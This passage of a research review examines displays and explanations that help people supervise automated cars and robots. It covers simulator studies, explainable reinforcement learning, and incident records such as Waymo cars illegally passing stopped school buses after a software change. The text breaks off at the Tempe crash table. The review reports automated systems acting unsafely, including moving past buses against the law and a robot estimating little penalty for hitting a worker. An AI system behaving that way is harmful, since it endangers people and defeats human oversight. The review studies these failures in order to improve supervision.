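The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Driving Simulation Study Showed Trajectory Pointers in Automated Driving Systems Improved Driver Interventions* (2024), a summary of this experiment, misleadingly reports that the displays can reduce collisions by 56 to 90%. Those figures are the shares of drivers in each group who avoided the object (13 of 23, or 56.5%, and 19 of 21, or 90.5%). They would be reductions in collisions only compared with a hypothetical group in which nobody took over. No group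 drove without a display, so the baseline was the display with occasional notices. Compared with that baseline, the collision rate fell by 78%, from 10 of 23 drivers to 2 of 21.

The summary also describes the extra time as an "82.7 percent faster reaction", which confuses the time left before the collision with the time drivers took to react. If drivers could have spotted the problem when the yellow triangle failed to appear, 8.2 seconds before the collision, they took about 4.2 seconds to put their hands on the wheel with the continuous path and 6.0 seconds with the notices. Their reaction would then be about 30% faster with the continuous path.

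Both groups in this experiment had the same indicator of what the car had detected, a yellow triangle, and its absence was a sign that the car had missed the object. This shared indicator, which the designers treated as a detail, is the experiment's most useful feature for choosing between perception displays and plan displays. One group was also shown a continuous path and avoided many more collisions. Without the path, a missing triangle was not enough for 10 of 23 drivers to avoid a collision. However, a triangle on a small icon is easier to overlook than a box in the driver's line of sight, and each participant met only one fault.

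### Watching the ride as a passenger

In a larger body of work, people rate displays while they watch a car drive. In *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust*, Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022) showed 216 people online a video of a ride through a busy city centre, overlaid with three layers in every combination. The detection layer coloured in pedestrians, vehicles and signs. The prediction layer marked whether each pedestrian meant to cross and where each vehicle would go. The manoeuvre layer showed the car's own path.

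No layer significantly affected overall situation awareness. The prediction layer raised mental workload from 9.9 to 12.4 on a 20-point scale. Viewers' trust was lower when the car's own path was shown (3.11 on a five-point scale) than when it was not (3.54).

A year later, Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles on Trust*, found instead that trust was higher with the path (3.71) than without it (3.41). The 238 participants watched a drive recorded with a prototype vehicle, and the path came from a working planner. With the path, people also found it slightly clearer what the car would do next. Overall awareness again did not change.

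The disagreement about trust has several possible causes. The first video showed a crowded centre and the second a calmer town. In the first, the researchers drew the path by hand, but real neural networks produced the detections and pedestrian predictions, with visible flicker and mistakes. Viewers of the first video also thought the car recognised more pedestrians without the prediction layer than with it. Colley and colleagues take this as a sign that people overtrust a car whose workings they can't see, and a display that lowers trust by revealing real errors is working as it should.

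Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2026) write in *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* that the 2022 experiment found the car's path increased trust, but the numbers in the original paper show the opposite.

In their own experiment, an algorithm tuned displays to individual viewers. It changed 16 settings, such as the size and transparency of the car's path, and used people's ratings to choose the next version to try. The experiment ran over three days with 74 participants. Those whose display kept adapting reported less workload and more trust than those whose display stopped changing after the first day. In the adapting group, average trust rose from 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5.

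This method is good for designing a display that people like but risky for designing one that helps them supervise the car. The algorithm searches for settings that raise trust and perceived safety, and the ratings contain no information about when the car deserves less trust. Colley and colleagues note that they did not measure situation awareness, actual safety or takeovers, and that the changes could affect how well people monitor the car.

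Objective measures of awareness are less common. *Catch My Drift* (Lindemann, Lee and Rigoll, 2018) used one alongside participants' own ratings in a mixed-reality simulator. The windscreen display combined what the car perceived with information about its driving decisions. Both measures improved significantly, with a medium effect in good visibility and a large one in bad visibility. This suggests that a combined display is most useful when the driver can't see the road well. But the car was fully automated, so the participants were passengers who never had to take over. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of showing what the car perceived from the effect of showing its decisions.

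### Why the results seem to clash

Most of the apparent conflict between these experiments comes from differences in what the researchers compared and what they asked people to do. Boxes help in one experiment and have no effect in another, showing a path prevents collisions in one and has no direct effect in another, and trust goes both up and down.

| Experiment | Displays compared | Task | Faults staged per person |
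|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | None, boxes, path, both | Take over in a simulator | Six missed hazards, after one for practice |
| Australian photographs | Path, path with boxes | Answer yes or no | Unsafe paths in about half the photographs |
| Toyota simulator | Continuous path, notices of path changes | Take over in a simulator | One missed object |
| Colley and colleagues, 2022 | Every mix of detections, predictions and path | Rate a video | None |
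| Colley and colleagues, 2023 | Every mix of predictions and path | Rate a video | None |

The results for boxes are what one would expect if boxes reveal missed objects and little else. Wang and colleagues staged perception faults, which a missing box made visible, and boxes raised self-rated awareness. The photographs with boxes in effect showed planning faults, where all the boxes were correct, and boxes made no difference.

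The results for the path are harder to reconcile, because both simulator experiments staged missed objects. One difference is that the Toyota researchers compared a continuous path with a display of occasional notices, which may have reassured people when no notice appeared, whereas Wang and colleagues compared the path with an empty windscreen. If the occasional notices were worse than no display, the Toyota result overstates the value of the path.

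The other difference is how much room there was for improvement. Drivers in the Toyota experiment had watched the car work properly for about 20 minutes, and only 57% of the group with occasional notices avoided the object. Drivers in Wang and colleagues' experiment had practised on a failure and then met six more, so they had good reason to watch closely, and 85% of takeovers succeeded across all displays. A display can't improve results much when most drivers already catch the fault. Real drivers are probably more like those in the Toyota experiment, or worse, since a real car may drive for months between failures.

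Trust is the least useful of these measures for comparing displays. In the photo experiment, it averaged 5.5 out of 7 when the path was safe and 2.2 when it was unsafe, so people adjusted their trust to what the path showed. That is better than a uniform increase in trust, which is what comparisons of a display with no display usually measure. The two results are compatible, because a path could lower trust in a car that is about to crash and still leave trust higher than an empty windscreen would.

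#### Do two displays overload the driver?

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, drivers who saw both the boxes and the path rated their awareness lower than those who saw only the boxes, even though boxes can reveal missed objects and a path can reveal bad plans. The researchers suggest that too much or badly organised information may have overloaded the drivers, but they did not measure workload, so this is a guess. The difference could also come from the particular 12 people in each group.

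Other results suggest that workload depends on crowding rather than on the number of displays. In the 2022 experiment by Colley and colleagues, the prediction layer raised workload and visual clutter, but the detections and the car's own path did not. Predictions add a symbol for every pedestrian and vehicle, so there are many in a busy street, while the car's own path is a single line. In the 2023 experiment, set in a calmer town, predicted paths for other vehicles had no significant effect on workload.

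The 2022 experiment gives some support for combining boxes and path. Showing what the car had detected improved people's reported understanding only when the video also showed the car's own path. This makes sense, because a path that bends for no visible reason is confusing, and a coloured pedestrian beside it shows why it bends. Colley and colleagues recommend showing all three layers and letting people switch each one off.

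The photo experiment found no drawback to adding boxes, but its participants had unlimited time and could not have been overloaded the way a driver can. The evidence that boxes plus a path overload drivers is therefore one comparison of self-ratings, with 12 drivers on each side. That justifies testing a combined display before installing it, but not ruling one out.

### An experiment that could settle it

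The missing experiment would test each of the four displays from Wang and colleagues' study under two kinds of fault. In the first, the car fails to detect a pedestrian. In the second, it detects him and draws a box around him but still plans a path through him. Boxes should help drivers only with the first fault, while showing the planned path should help with both. If boxes also helped with the second, that would undermine the theoretical case for plan displays.

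Faults would have to be rare and come without warning. Each driver might supervise the car for an hour or more, without a practice fault beforehand, and encounter one fault of each kind in random order. The drive should also include scenes that look dangerous but that the car handles properly, such as when it brakes late for a pedestrian but still stops in time. Otherwise, a driver who brakes at everything would get a perfect score.

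The simulator would continue each event after the driver intervened, so that swerving into the next lane would count as a failure. It would record collisions, needless interventions and how much time was left when the driver first acted. To measure awareness, the researchers could freeze the simulation and ask drivers what the car was about to do. They would do this with a separate group, because freezing it for the main group would warn those drivers that something was about to happen. The researchers could collect trust ratings at the end.

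Experiments should use boxes and paths produced by working software, including the flicker and the occasional box around a shadow. If drivers learn to ignore missing boxes because most missing boxes are harmless, an experiment with perfect boxes can't detect it.

Such an experiment would need many more people. Suppose 60% of drivers catch a fault with one display and 80% with another. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers need about 80 drivers per display, nearly seven times as many as Wang and colleagues had. Four displays would take 320 drivers if each driver faced both faults. But only the first fault is a real surprise, so researchers might count only first faults, which would double the number to 640. Detecting an overload effect might take even more drivers, since any drop in the share who catch a fault when boxes are added to a path is probably smaller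 than 20 percentage points.

The resulting catch rates could replace the invented ones in the earlier calculation of how the choice between boxes and a path depends on the mix of faults. If all four groups caught few faults, the money would be better spent on automatic checks and alarms.

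## Experiments with people supervising robots and software agents

The simulator experiments measured whether drivers acted in time. Experiments with game agents and slower robots mostly measure whether people understand the machine well enough to describe, predict or repair it. People need that understanding before they can act in time.

### Four ways to explain a game agent

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) compared attention maps with reward breakdowns, which chart the separate gains and losses that an agent expects from each possible action. The 124 participants came from a university, but none was studying computer science or had taken an AI course.

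Participants watched an agent play a simple war game. At each turn, the agent had to attack an object in one of four quadrants of a map. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for harm to itself or its allies. All participants saw the same 14 decisions. For each one, they looked at the map and predicted which object the agent would attack. Then they saw what it did, along with their group's explanation: attention maps, reward breakdowns, both or neither. At the end, they wrote descriptions of how the agent made its decisions, which the researchers scored.

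Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with neither. When the groups were pooled, people who had seen reward breakdowns did better than people who hadn't (*p* = 0.01). The benefit of attention maps was weaker and could more easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.09).

### How a reward breakdown works

An agent of this kind learns by trial and error to estimate how many points it will collect from now on if it takes a given action. It then takes the action with the highest estimate. A single total gives no clue to what it consists of. But if the designers split the reward into types, the agent can learn a separate estimate for each type, and these add up to the total:

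Q(*a*) = Q₁(*a*) + Q₂(*a*) + … + Qₙ(*a*)

Here Q(*a*) is the total for action *a*, and each term on the right covers one type of reward. The game agent had six types, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. A warehouse robot might have three. With invented numbers, this could be its breakdown as it approaches the worker in the aisle:

| Expected gain or loss | Drive on | Slow down | Stop |
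|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering the shelf on time | +10 | +8 | +3 |
| Hitting a person | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Shaking the load | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Total | +9 | +6.5 | +1 |

The robot will drive on because 9 is the highest total, so the bottom row works like a plan display that shows one step ahead. The second row is more alarming because the robot's expected loss from hitting a person is only 1 point, even with a worker standing in its path. In a working robot that figure might be −50, which would bring the total for driving on to −40 and rule it out.

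The chart doesn't show why the figure is low. The detector may have missed the worker, the predictor may have predicted that he would step aside, or the designers may have set the penalty too low. An operator can stop the robot without knowing the cause, but an engineer would have to find it.

A reward breakdown shows the numbers the robot adds up to choose its action, so it is faithful to that choice, while an attention map or a stated reason may not be. The numbers are estimates and can be wrong. Many robots have no such numbers to show, including any VLA that has only learned to copy human demonstrations, because it has never estimated rewards.

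### A flaw that behaviour did not reveal

The game agent wrongly predicted heavy losses from harming its allies even when it was evaluating an attack on an enemy. During training, it had sometimes acted at random and hit its own side, and its estimates included the losses from those accidents. The random actions stopped when training ended, but the estimates did not change. Anderson and colleagues call this "paranoia". It was hard to detect from the agent's behavior, since the agent appeared never to attack an ally unless it had no other option.

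Eight participants described this flaw, and all eight had seen reward breakdowns. About half of all participants had seen them, so if the breakdowns made no difference, the chance that all eight would come from that half is about 1 in 256. Still, only about one in eight of the people who saw the breakdowns described the flaw. An operator with such a chart might spot a hidden flaw that nobody without one could see, but most operators would probably miss it.

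Attention maps seemed to help participants notice something else, which was that the agent changed its behaviour when it was close to destruction and tended to go on what the researchers call "suicide" missions. Fifteen participants mentioned such a change, and ten of them had seen attention maps. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 15% of the time, so this is much weaker evidence than the result for the flaw.

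#### Better descriptions, but not better predictions

The prediction results were less encouraging. Accuracy varied widely from one decision to the next, and no group improved with practice. On four of the 14 decisions, at least 75% of the people given no explanation were right, so explanations had little room to improve accuracy. On decisions that went against people's intuition, no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing.

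In one of these, the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest. Everyone who had seen only reward breakdowns predicted this wrongly, apparently because the choice depended on the agent's own health, which the attention maps highlighted. In another, the agent attacked an enemy elsewhere instead of protecting an ally. The paper gives two conflicting figures, 15% and 23%, for the share of participants who predicted this. Most of those who did had seen reward breakdowns.

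On three other decisions, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the group with neither was the most accurate. People without explanations could apply a simple rule, such as assuming that the agent attacks the weakest enemy. Some of those with both tried to account for everything they had seen. The agent had six reward types, four possible actions and five kinds of attention map, so a single decision could involve up to 120 maps. Participants had eight minutes for each decision after the first. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

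The people who gave the best general account of the agent were sometimes the worst at predicting its next move, which is what an operator mainly needs to do. But the test was harder than it would be on a live screen, because participants saw each explanation only after the agent had acted and had to predict from what they remembered of earlier decisions. If they had seen the current reward breakdown before predicting, they could have picked the action with the highest total.

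Predictions are also hard to score. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025) argue that counting answers as right or wrong hides real differences between people, especially when an agent has many options. They propose partial credit based on how highly the agent itself rated the predicted action. This is a sensible way to measure understanding, but it could be a very poor way to measure how safely someone supervises a robot. If a robot about to hit a worker rates driving on at 9 and stopping at 8.9, a supervisor who predicts that it will stop earns nearly full credit but doesn't intervene to prevent the collision.

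### Choosing which moments to show

Reward breakdowns and attention maps explain one decision at a time, while a behaviour summary uses a short set of clips to show how an agent acts in general. The HIGHLIGHTS method automatically picks clips of moments when the choice of action matters most, which are those where the agent's estimated score is far higher for its best action than for an alternative.

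Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, tested these summaries on 133 people. They trained three agents to play Pac-Man with different rewards. One, for example, was rewarded only for eating power pills. Each summary had five clips, chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS or at random. Half of the groups also saw a green attention map over the video.

Participants judged which of two agents played better. They were right 54% of the time with random clips, barely better than guessing, and 70% of the time with selected clips. With attention maps added, the figures were 65% and 71%, but neither gain was statistically significant. The selected clips also helped people identify which objects mattered to each agent, but the maps did not. People who saw maps with the selected clips described the agents' strategies slightly better, though this difference could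 also be due to chance.

Most participants didn't mention the maps when they justified their answers. In pilot tests, some people thought an agent was good because its attention was spread over many areas, when in fact it hadn't yet learned which areas were important. An operator could likewise see a poor robot's diffuse map as a sign of thoroughness rather than a warning.

#### Clips with reward breakdowns

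A year later, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) replaced the attention maps with reward breakdowns in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They used Pac-Man again, with 159 participants, and a highway simulation, with 127. Participants judged which of two rewards an agent prioritized, such as driving fast or keeping to the right-hand lane, or whether it had no preference.

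Reward breakdowns improved these judgements in both settings. Using HIGHLIGHTS to select the moments helped only in Pac-Man, and combining it with reward breakdowns was no better overall than showing breakdowns of randomly chosen moments.

The combination may have helped when the agent's priorities were close. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and people judged its priorities with these success rates:

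| Explanation | Correct |
|---|---|
| Selected moments with reward breakdowns | 55% |
| Random moments with reward breakdowns | 44% |
| Selected clips only | 26% |
| Random clips only | 18% |

People who only watched the car drive scored below the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. The gap between 55% and 44% is well within the margin of error.

The task suited the breakdowns, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge, because the charts show more or less what people were asked about. But the charts left out how strongly the agent avoided collisions, which a supervisor would also have wanted to know. Every driving agent lost 3 points for a crash, and a crash ended the drive, but the charts had bars only for speeding up, changing lanes and keeping right. For a robot that works near people, the charts should have a separate bar for harm to a person.

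HIGHLIGHTS has a related weakness as a safety tool, because it uses the agent's own estimates to decide what is important. A robot that is working properly estimates a large loss from driving at a worker, so the method would select that encounter. If a robot estimates almost no loss, the method would rate the encounter as no more important than an empty aisle, and might leave the clip that an operator most needs to see out of the summary.

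### When attention maps help and when they mislead

Attention maps may be harder to use in games, where agents make long sequences of decisions. There is much more evidence for still images. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 experiments in which people used attention maps from image-recognition models. Forty-seven of them compared showing a map with showing no explanation. Of these, 55% found at least one benefit, 70% at least one null result and 30% at least one harm. The figures add up to more than 100% because one experiment can have several results.

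Such counts don't reflect how large or careful each experiment was. Of the 68, only about half reported statistical tests on people's performance. The review's comparison of tasks is more useful. In some experiments people had to judge the AI, for example by deciding whether it relied on the wrong part of the image. In others they had to judge the image, such as an X-ray, with the AI's help.

Maps were most consistently useful for discovering that a model relied on something it shouldn't, such as the background. They rarely helped people understand why a model confused two similar things, probably because the maps looked much the same for right and wrong answers. Maps helped people judge the AI mostly when it was wrong, but helped them judge the image only when the AI was right.

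That last case is the dangerous one because people tend to infer that the AI is correct when the map highlights a sensible region. In several experiments, maps made people agree more with the AI without making them more accurate, and people repeated its mistakes, particularly when the maps were easy to use. In one experiment, maps led doctors to diagnose disease in images of healthy patients. In another, on chess, people overlooked important features that the map did not highlight.

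Supervising a robot involves both kinds of task. Operators judge the AI when they see a worker and check whether the map is bright over him. When they use the map to find out who is in the aisle, they are judging the image and may overlook anyone the map leaves dark. Looking at the video first and bringing up the map afterwards would probably be safer. Even then, the tests on VLAs showed that a bright patch in the right place is poor evidence that the robot will act correctly, and Müller's findings suggest that people will usually take it as good evidence.

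Müller also found that attention maps did worse than other kinds of explanation, or extended versions of the maps, in 76% of the 25 experiments that compared them. None of the experiments used video, so the review can't show how well people follow a map that changes as a robot moves.

An earlier experiment suggests that people find attention maps hard to read. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, made maps for Pac-Man by removing one object at a time and measuring how much the agent's expected score changed. These maps mark whole objects, which should make them easier to read than maps that colour individual pixels. Forty people watched five-second clips and judged whether three frames of maps came from the clip they had just seen. They were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy rose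 from 56.5% in the first half of the test to 65.5% in the second, so practice may remove some of the difficulty.

### Importance scores around a moving robot

In *Immersive Explainability*, de Heuvel, Müller and colleagues (2025) drew importance scores on the objects themselves to make the scores easier to read. Twenty-four people in virtual reality stood near a mobile robot as it drove towards a goal past five obstacles. The obstacles had white outlines, which were thicker for those with more influence on the robot's speed. Another display showed the beams of the robot's laser scanner, and participants saw it either alone or with the outlines.

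The robot drove for three seconds and stopped. Participants then ranked the five obstacles by their importance to the robot, and the researchers compared each ranking with the robot's scores. Agreement, measured from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect match, averaged 0.52 with outlines and 0.42 without. Five obstacles form ten pairs, so on average people put about 7.6 pairs in the right order with outlines and 7.1 without.

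The difference is statistically significant but small, especially since the outlines displayed the same scores that served as the correct answer. People without outlines did nearly as well by assuming that objects close to the robot or in its way mattered most. Showing the laser beams did not significantly improve the rankings, but it did make people feel better informed. They rated their own ability to perceive, understand and predict the robot at 4.6 out of 7 with no display, and at 5.5 or 5.6 with the outlines, the laser beams or both.

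Relying on the outlines to reveal faults would also be risky. At every moment, the software rescales the scores so that the most influential laser reading counts as 1 and the least influential as 0. If an update removed a robot's stopping rule and the robot barely responded to anything, whatever influenced it most would still get a thick outline, and that might well be the worker in front of it. The software also drops the sign of each score, so an object that makes the robot speed up looks the same as one that makes it slow down. A display for operators would need a fixed scale and different colours for the two effects.

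### Finding out why a robot has stopped

Explanations have clearer benefits when a robot has stopped and someone has to get it going again. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* and *Explainable AI for System Failures*, both by Das, Banerjee and Chernova, used a simulated robot that carries objects from a table to a kitchen counter. It could fail for six reasons, each with its own remedy: the object could be missing, hidden, too far away or too close to other objects, or the robot could be lost or have faulty motors.

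In the earlier experiment, 45 participants each watched 12 failures. Some learned only which action had failed, such as that the robot could not detect the object. Others also learned the reason, such as that something was hiding the object. Both explanations helped people identify the failed action, but adding the reason led to better choices of remedy. The shorter explanation made people more confident that they had identified the failed action, but it did not make the remedy seem easier to find.

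The second experiment added a short history, for example, that the robot had finished scanning the table before it failed. Seventy people diagnosed six failures without help, then twelve more with one of four explanations or none. The researchers measured how much each group improved.

Giving people both the reason and the history helped most with faults inside the robot, which the pictures could not show. For these faults, people who received both improved significantly more than the group without explanations at finding the cause (*p* = 0.002) and choosing the remedy (*p* = 0.04). For visible causes, such as a hidden object, the same explanations significantly improved only the diagnosis. This is consistent with a perception display already showing part of the answer for visible causes and nothing for internal ones.

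The researchers wrote these explanations knowing the cause of every failure, which a real robot would have to work out. They then trained a neural network to write the explanations from data such as the robot's position, its speed and the status of each action. In an office that was not in the training data, 82% of the network's explanations were correct on average. Another 41 people took part in a test of the best version. People given its explanations identified causes significantly better than people given none, and the test found no significant difference between the network's explanations and the handwritten ones. With only 12 to 15 people in each group, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

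It would be useful to know what people did when the network was wrong. A technician who reads that an object is too far away will move it closer, which won't help if the problem is that it's too close to other objects. The earlier version of the network was right 90% of the time, but about one in five of its explanations for motor faults described the robot as moving normally. An operator who relied on such an explanation would have had no reason to look for a fault.

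### Robots that report their own limits

A robot could also warn people before it fails. Cao and colleagues' block-arranging robot does this by checking its own assumptions, but they left user testing to future work. Its reports use labels such as "setup grippable", which operators would have to learn or have translated into plain language.

An experiment in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) comes closer to such a test. In each of three missions, a robot checked eight locations for threats and told its human partner what it had concluded about each one. One version of the robot was always right, while another had a faulty camera and missed threats detectable only by sight. Some versions also gave either a confidence level, such as 78%, or what two or three of the sensors had observed.

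These messages roughly follow the stages of the agent transparency model described earlier. The conclusion alone gives the robot's status, the sensor observations give its reasons, and the confidence level gives the chance that it is wrong. The type of message affected how often people followed the robot's advice and how often they decided correctly. With the faulty robot, people made better decisions when the explanations were better, probably because sensor observations let them notice when a reassuring conclusion was based on very little evidence.

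The share of correct decisions is a crude measure of such displays, however, because it mixes accepting good advice with rejecting bad advice. Suppose a robot's advice is good 80 times in 100:

- With one display, people accept 95% of the good advice and reject 40% of the bad. They decide correctly 84 times and follow bad advice 12 times.
- With another, they accept 90% of the good advice and reject 70% of the bad. They decide correctly 86 times and follow bad advice 6 times.

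The overall scores are almost the same, but the second display halves the number of dangerous decisions. Researchers studying transparency should therefore report both rates. They should also use a robot that is sometimes wrong, because one that is always right gives people no bad advice to reject.

A robot might also report what it has not learned properly. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot arm that asks a person for a demonstration and names the feature it is unsure about, such as a person or a laptop near its path. Otherwise the person would have to identify the feature by watching the arm make mistakes. Like the assumption checks, this presumably works only for features that the designers gave the robot a way to name.

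### Explanations before the shift starts

An operator with 3.5 seconds to stop a robot could not use most of these explanations in time. The participants in the war game had minutes for each decision. Septon and colleagues showed still pictures with their reward breakdowns because the charts take time to read. The robot in virtual reality stopped before anyone had to answer, and the kitchen robot had already failed. No one in these experiments had to keep watch for a rare fault and stop a moving machine before it did damage.

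The participants were also mostly students and online workers who had never seen the machine before. Trained operators might benefit more from the same displays. In the experiment by Huber and colleagues, people with some background in AI picked the better agent 75% to 83% of the time with attention maps and 53% of the time with only the selected clips. But each group had only four or five such people, so this is weak evidence.

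Reward breakdowns and behaviour summaries may be more useful in training. Before a shift, an operator has time to study how the robot weighs a late delivery against the risk of hitting someone, and to watch clips of it meeting people in aisles. That knowledge would help the operator interpret a box or a path on the screen more quickly during the shift. The clips would have to include encounters with people even when the robot's own estimates did not mark them as important.

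The company would also have to repeat the exercise after every software update, because what the operator had learned might no longer be true. Comparing the old and new charts could expose a fault before the robot entered an aisle. For example, the operator could see that the expected loss from driving at a worker had shrunk from 50 points to 1.

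## Incident records and operator accounts from deployed systems

In the experiments, researchers chose the faults, and the participants knew they were in a study. Incident records come from working machines and the people who supervise them for a living. Few detailed records exist, and most concern cars.

### A wrong answer in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus, sent a question to a remote helper, got the wrong answer and drove past the bus. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, gives the sequence in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026):

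1. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped in the right-hand lane of a four-lane street to pick up students. It flashed its red lights and extended two stop arms on the driver's side. Texas law requires other drivers to stop and wait.
2. The Waymo car, which was empty and coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop.
3. Three cars passed the bus in the lane next to it.
4. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
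5. A fourth car passed the bus, this time in the lane to the right of the Waymo car.
6. A helper in Novi, Michigan, replied "No".
7. The Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same.

There was no crash. The weather was clear and it was daylight. The NTSB describes this account as preliminary and has not yet determined a probable cause.

The NTSB does not say what was on the helper's screen, and nobody else seems to have published it. Waymo's helpers can normally see live video and what the car perceives, so this one probably had some view of the bus. It is unknown whether the stop arms were visible in that view, or whether the screen showed what the car would do after a "No" answer.

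The helper may have treated the question as a labelling task, because it was about perception and did not mention the action that depended on the answer. If the helper was 95% sure that the signals were off, "no" was the best answer to the question as written. But if wrongly passing a bus is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should drive on only if the helper is more than 99% sure. With a prompt such as "I am about to pass this bus; are its lights off and its stop arms in?", the helper would have known to apply the stricter standard.

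The other reading is that the helper misjudged the scene and that explaining the vehicle's action would not have helped. Most people who drive in the US know why the signals on a school bus matter, so the helper probably knew the consequence of a "No". A helper who believed the signals were off would also have seen nothing wrong with a path past the bus. In that case the remedy is a better display of what the vehicle sees, such as a close-up of the stop arms, or a second helper's opinion.

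The published facts fit both readings, but the second needs fewer assumptions because the helper got a plain factual question wrong. Four human drivers had also passed the bus by then, which may have made it look inactive or briefly blocked the view. But a prompt that named the action might still have made the helper look for longer. Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that it measures helpers by handling time as well as correctness, so helpers have some reason to answer quickly.

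#### Why the car accepted the answer

The car had stopped by itself before it sent the question, so its software must have had some evidence that the bus was loading. Waymo says its cars can reject a helper's advice, and all seven companies in Senator Edward Markey's inquiry gave some form of this assurance. In *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), Markey's office argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on it.

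The assurance is probably sounder for some kinds of advice than for others. Waymo's letter describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. The car could check that advice against its own sensors. When a car asks whether a bus has active signals because its software can't tell, it has much less to check the answer against. It could still treat a "No" as evidence and stay stopped if its own estimate strongly indicated that the signals were active.

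Markey's office also asks whether the helper held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection delivered outdated information. The lack of a licence seems an unlikely explanation, because the helper was in Michigan and Waymo's helpers without US licences work in the Philippines. A slow connection also seems unlikely, because Waymo says the typical one-way delay for its US centres is 150 milliseconds, and the stop arms were still out when the car drove past.

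### A fault that produced no question

Waymo cars had been passing school buses for months before this, and at least some of the earlier cases had a different cause. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles and reported the recall to the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

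According to the filing, cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes set off again while its lights were still flashing. Waymo had designed the cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road.

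A display of what the cars perceived could have been correct throughout. The cars were stopping for the buses, so they had detected them. The errors were in prediction and in the rule based on it. A stated reason such as "moving off to avoid blocking the bus" would have looked absurd beside video of a bus with its stop arms out. A display of the car's plan would have shown a path past the bus.

But no helper would have been looking at either display, because a car that had calculated that it should move would not have requested help. Waymo's engineers found the fault from fleet data, while analysing a rise in how often cars passed buses. The first known event was on 22 September, the company decided on a fix on 30 October, and every affected car had it by 17 November. The filing links the fault to 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

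#### After the repair

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026) reports that Austin had documented 23 incidents and Atlanta nine by late January 2026.

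On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA says most of the reported incidents happened after the repair was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

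Even a complete repair of the prediction fault would not have stopped helpers from giving wrong answers. On 12 January the car stopped, stayed stopped and sent a question, as the repair was meant to allow, but it still passed the bus. NHTSA has not said how many of the later incidents involved a helper. If many did, the company should look at its prompts and screens; otherwise, the driving software remains the main problem.

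The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running. A district spokesman told CBS News that Waymo refused. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks when a company should take its cars off the road after documented violations, and points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in them.

### What companies show their helpers

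In an inquiry by Senator Markey's office, all seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote helpers step in. The inquiry also found average one-way connection delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500 at May Mobility. Such delays matter much more for someone driving remotely than for someone answering a question about a parked bus.

The companies' letters cover staffing in more detail than screens, but three mention telling helpers what the vehicle plans to do. Motional's cars send helpers a proposed plan to approve or replace. May Mobility's helpers can suggest driving choices or approve ones that the vehicle proposes. Zoox writes that its helpers can see what the vehicle senses and what it plans to do. In any of these formats, the Austin request might have arrived as a proposal to drive past a bus. None of the companies published error rates, so it is unknown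 whether helpers make fewer mistakes that way. They could even make more if they got used to approving whatever the car suggested.

A company whose cars send questions to human helpers also needs enough helpers to answer them. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and some sent requests for confirmation before crossing. Waymo told California regulators in a filing that the cars wait until a helper has dealt with the request. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and waits grew longer. Waymo has about 43 cars for each helper on duty. If every car sent a request at once and each took 20 seconds to answer, the last car would wait about 14 minutes. More detailed explanations would lengthen the waits if helpers needed more time to read them.

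The public record contains almost nothing from the helpers themselves. None of the seven letters quotes one, and it is hard to find interviews in which working helpers describe what they need on their screens. The closest substitute is the companies' accounts of how they handle mistakes. May Mobility recreates badly handled sessions in simulation for training. Waymo immediately withdraws a helper's certification after a mistake and requires retraining. Waymo's policy may keep standards high, but it also gives helpers a reason not to report a confusing prompt.

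### Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The car was driving itself with a safety operator behind the wheel. The NTSB's 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, reconstructs what the software did:

| Seconds before impact | How the software classed her | What it did |
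|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Kept going |
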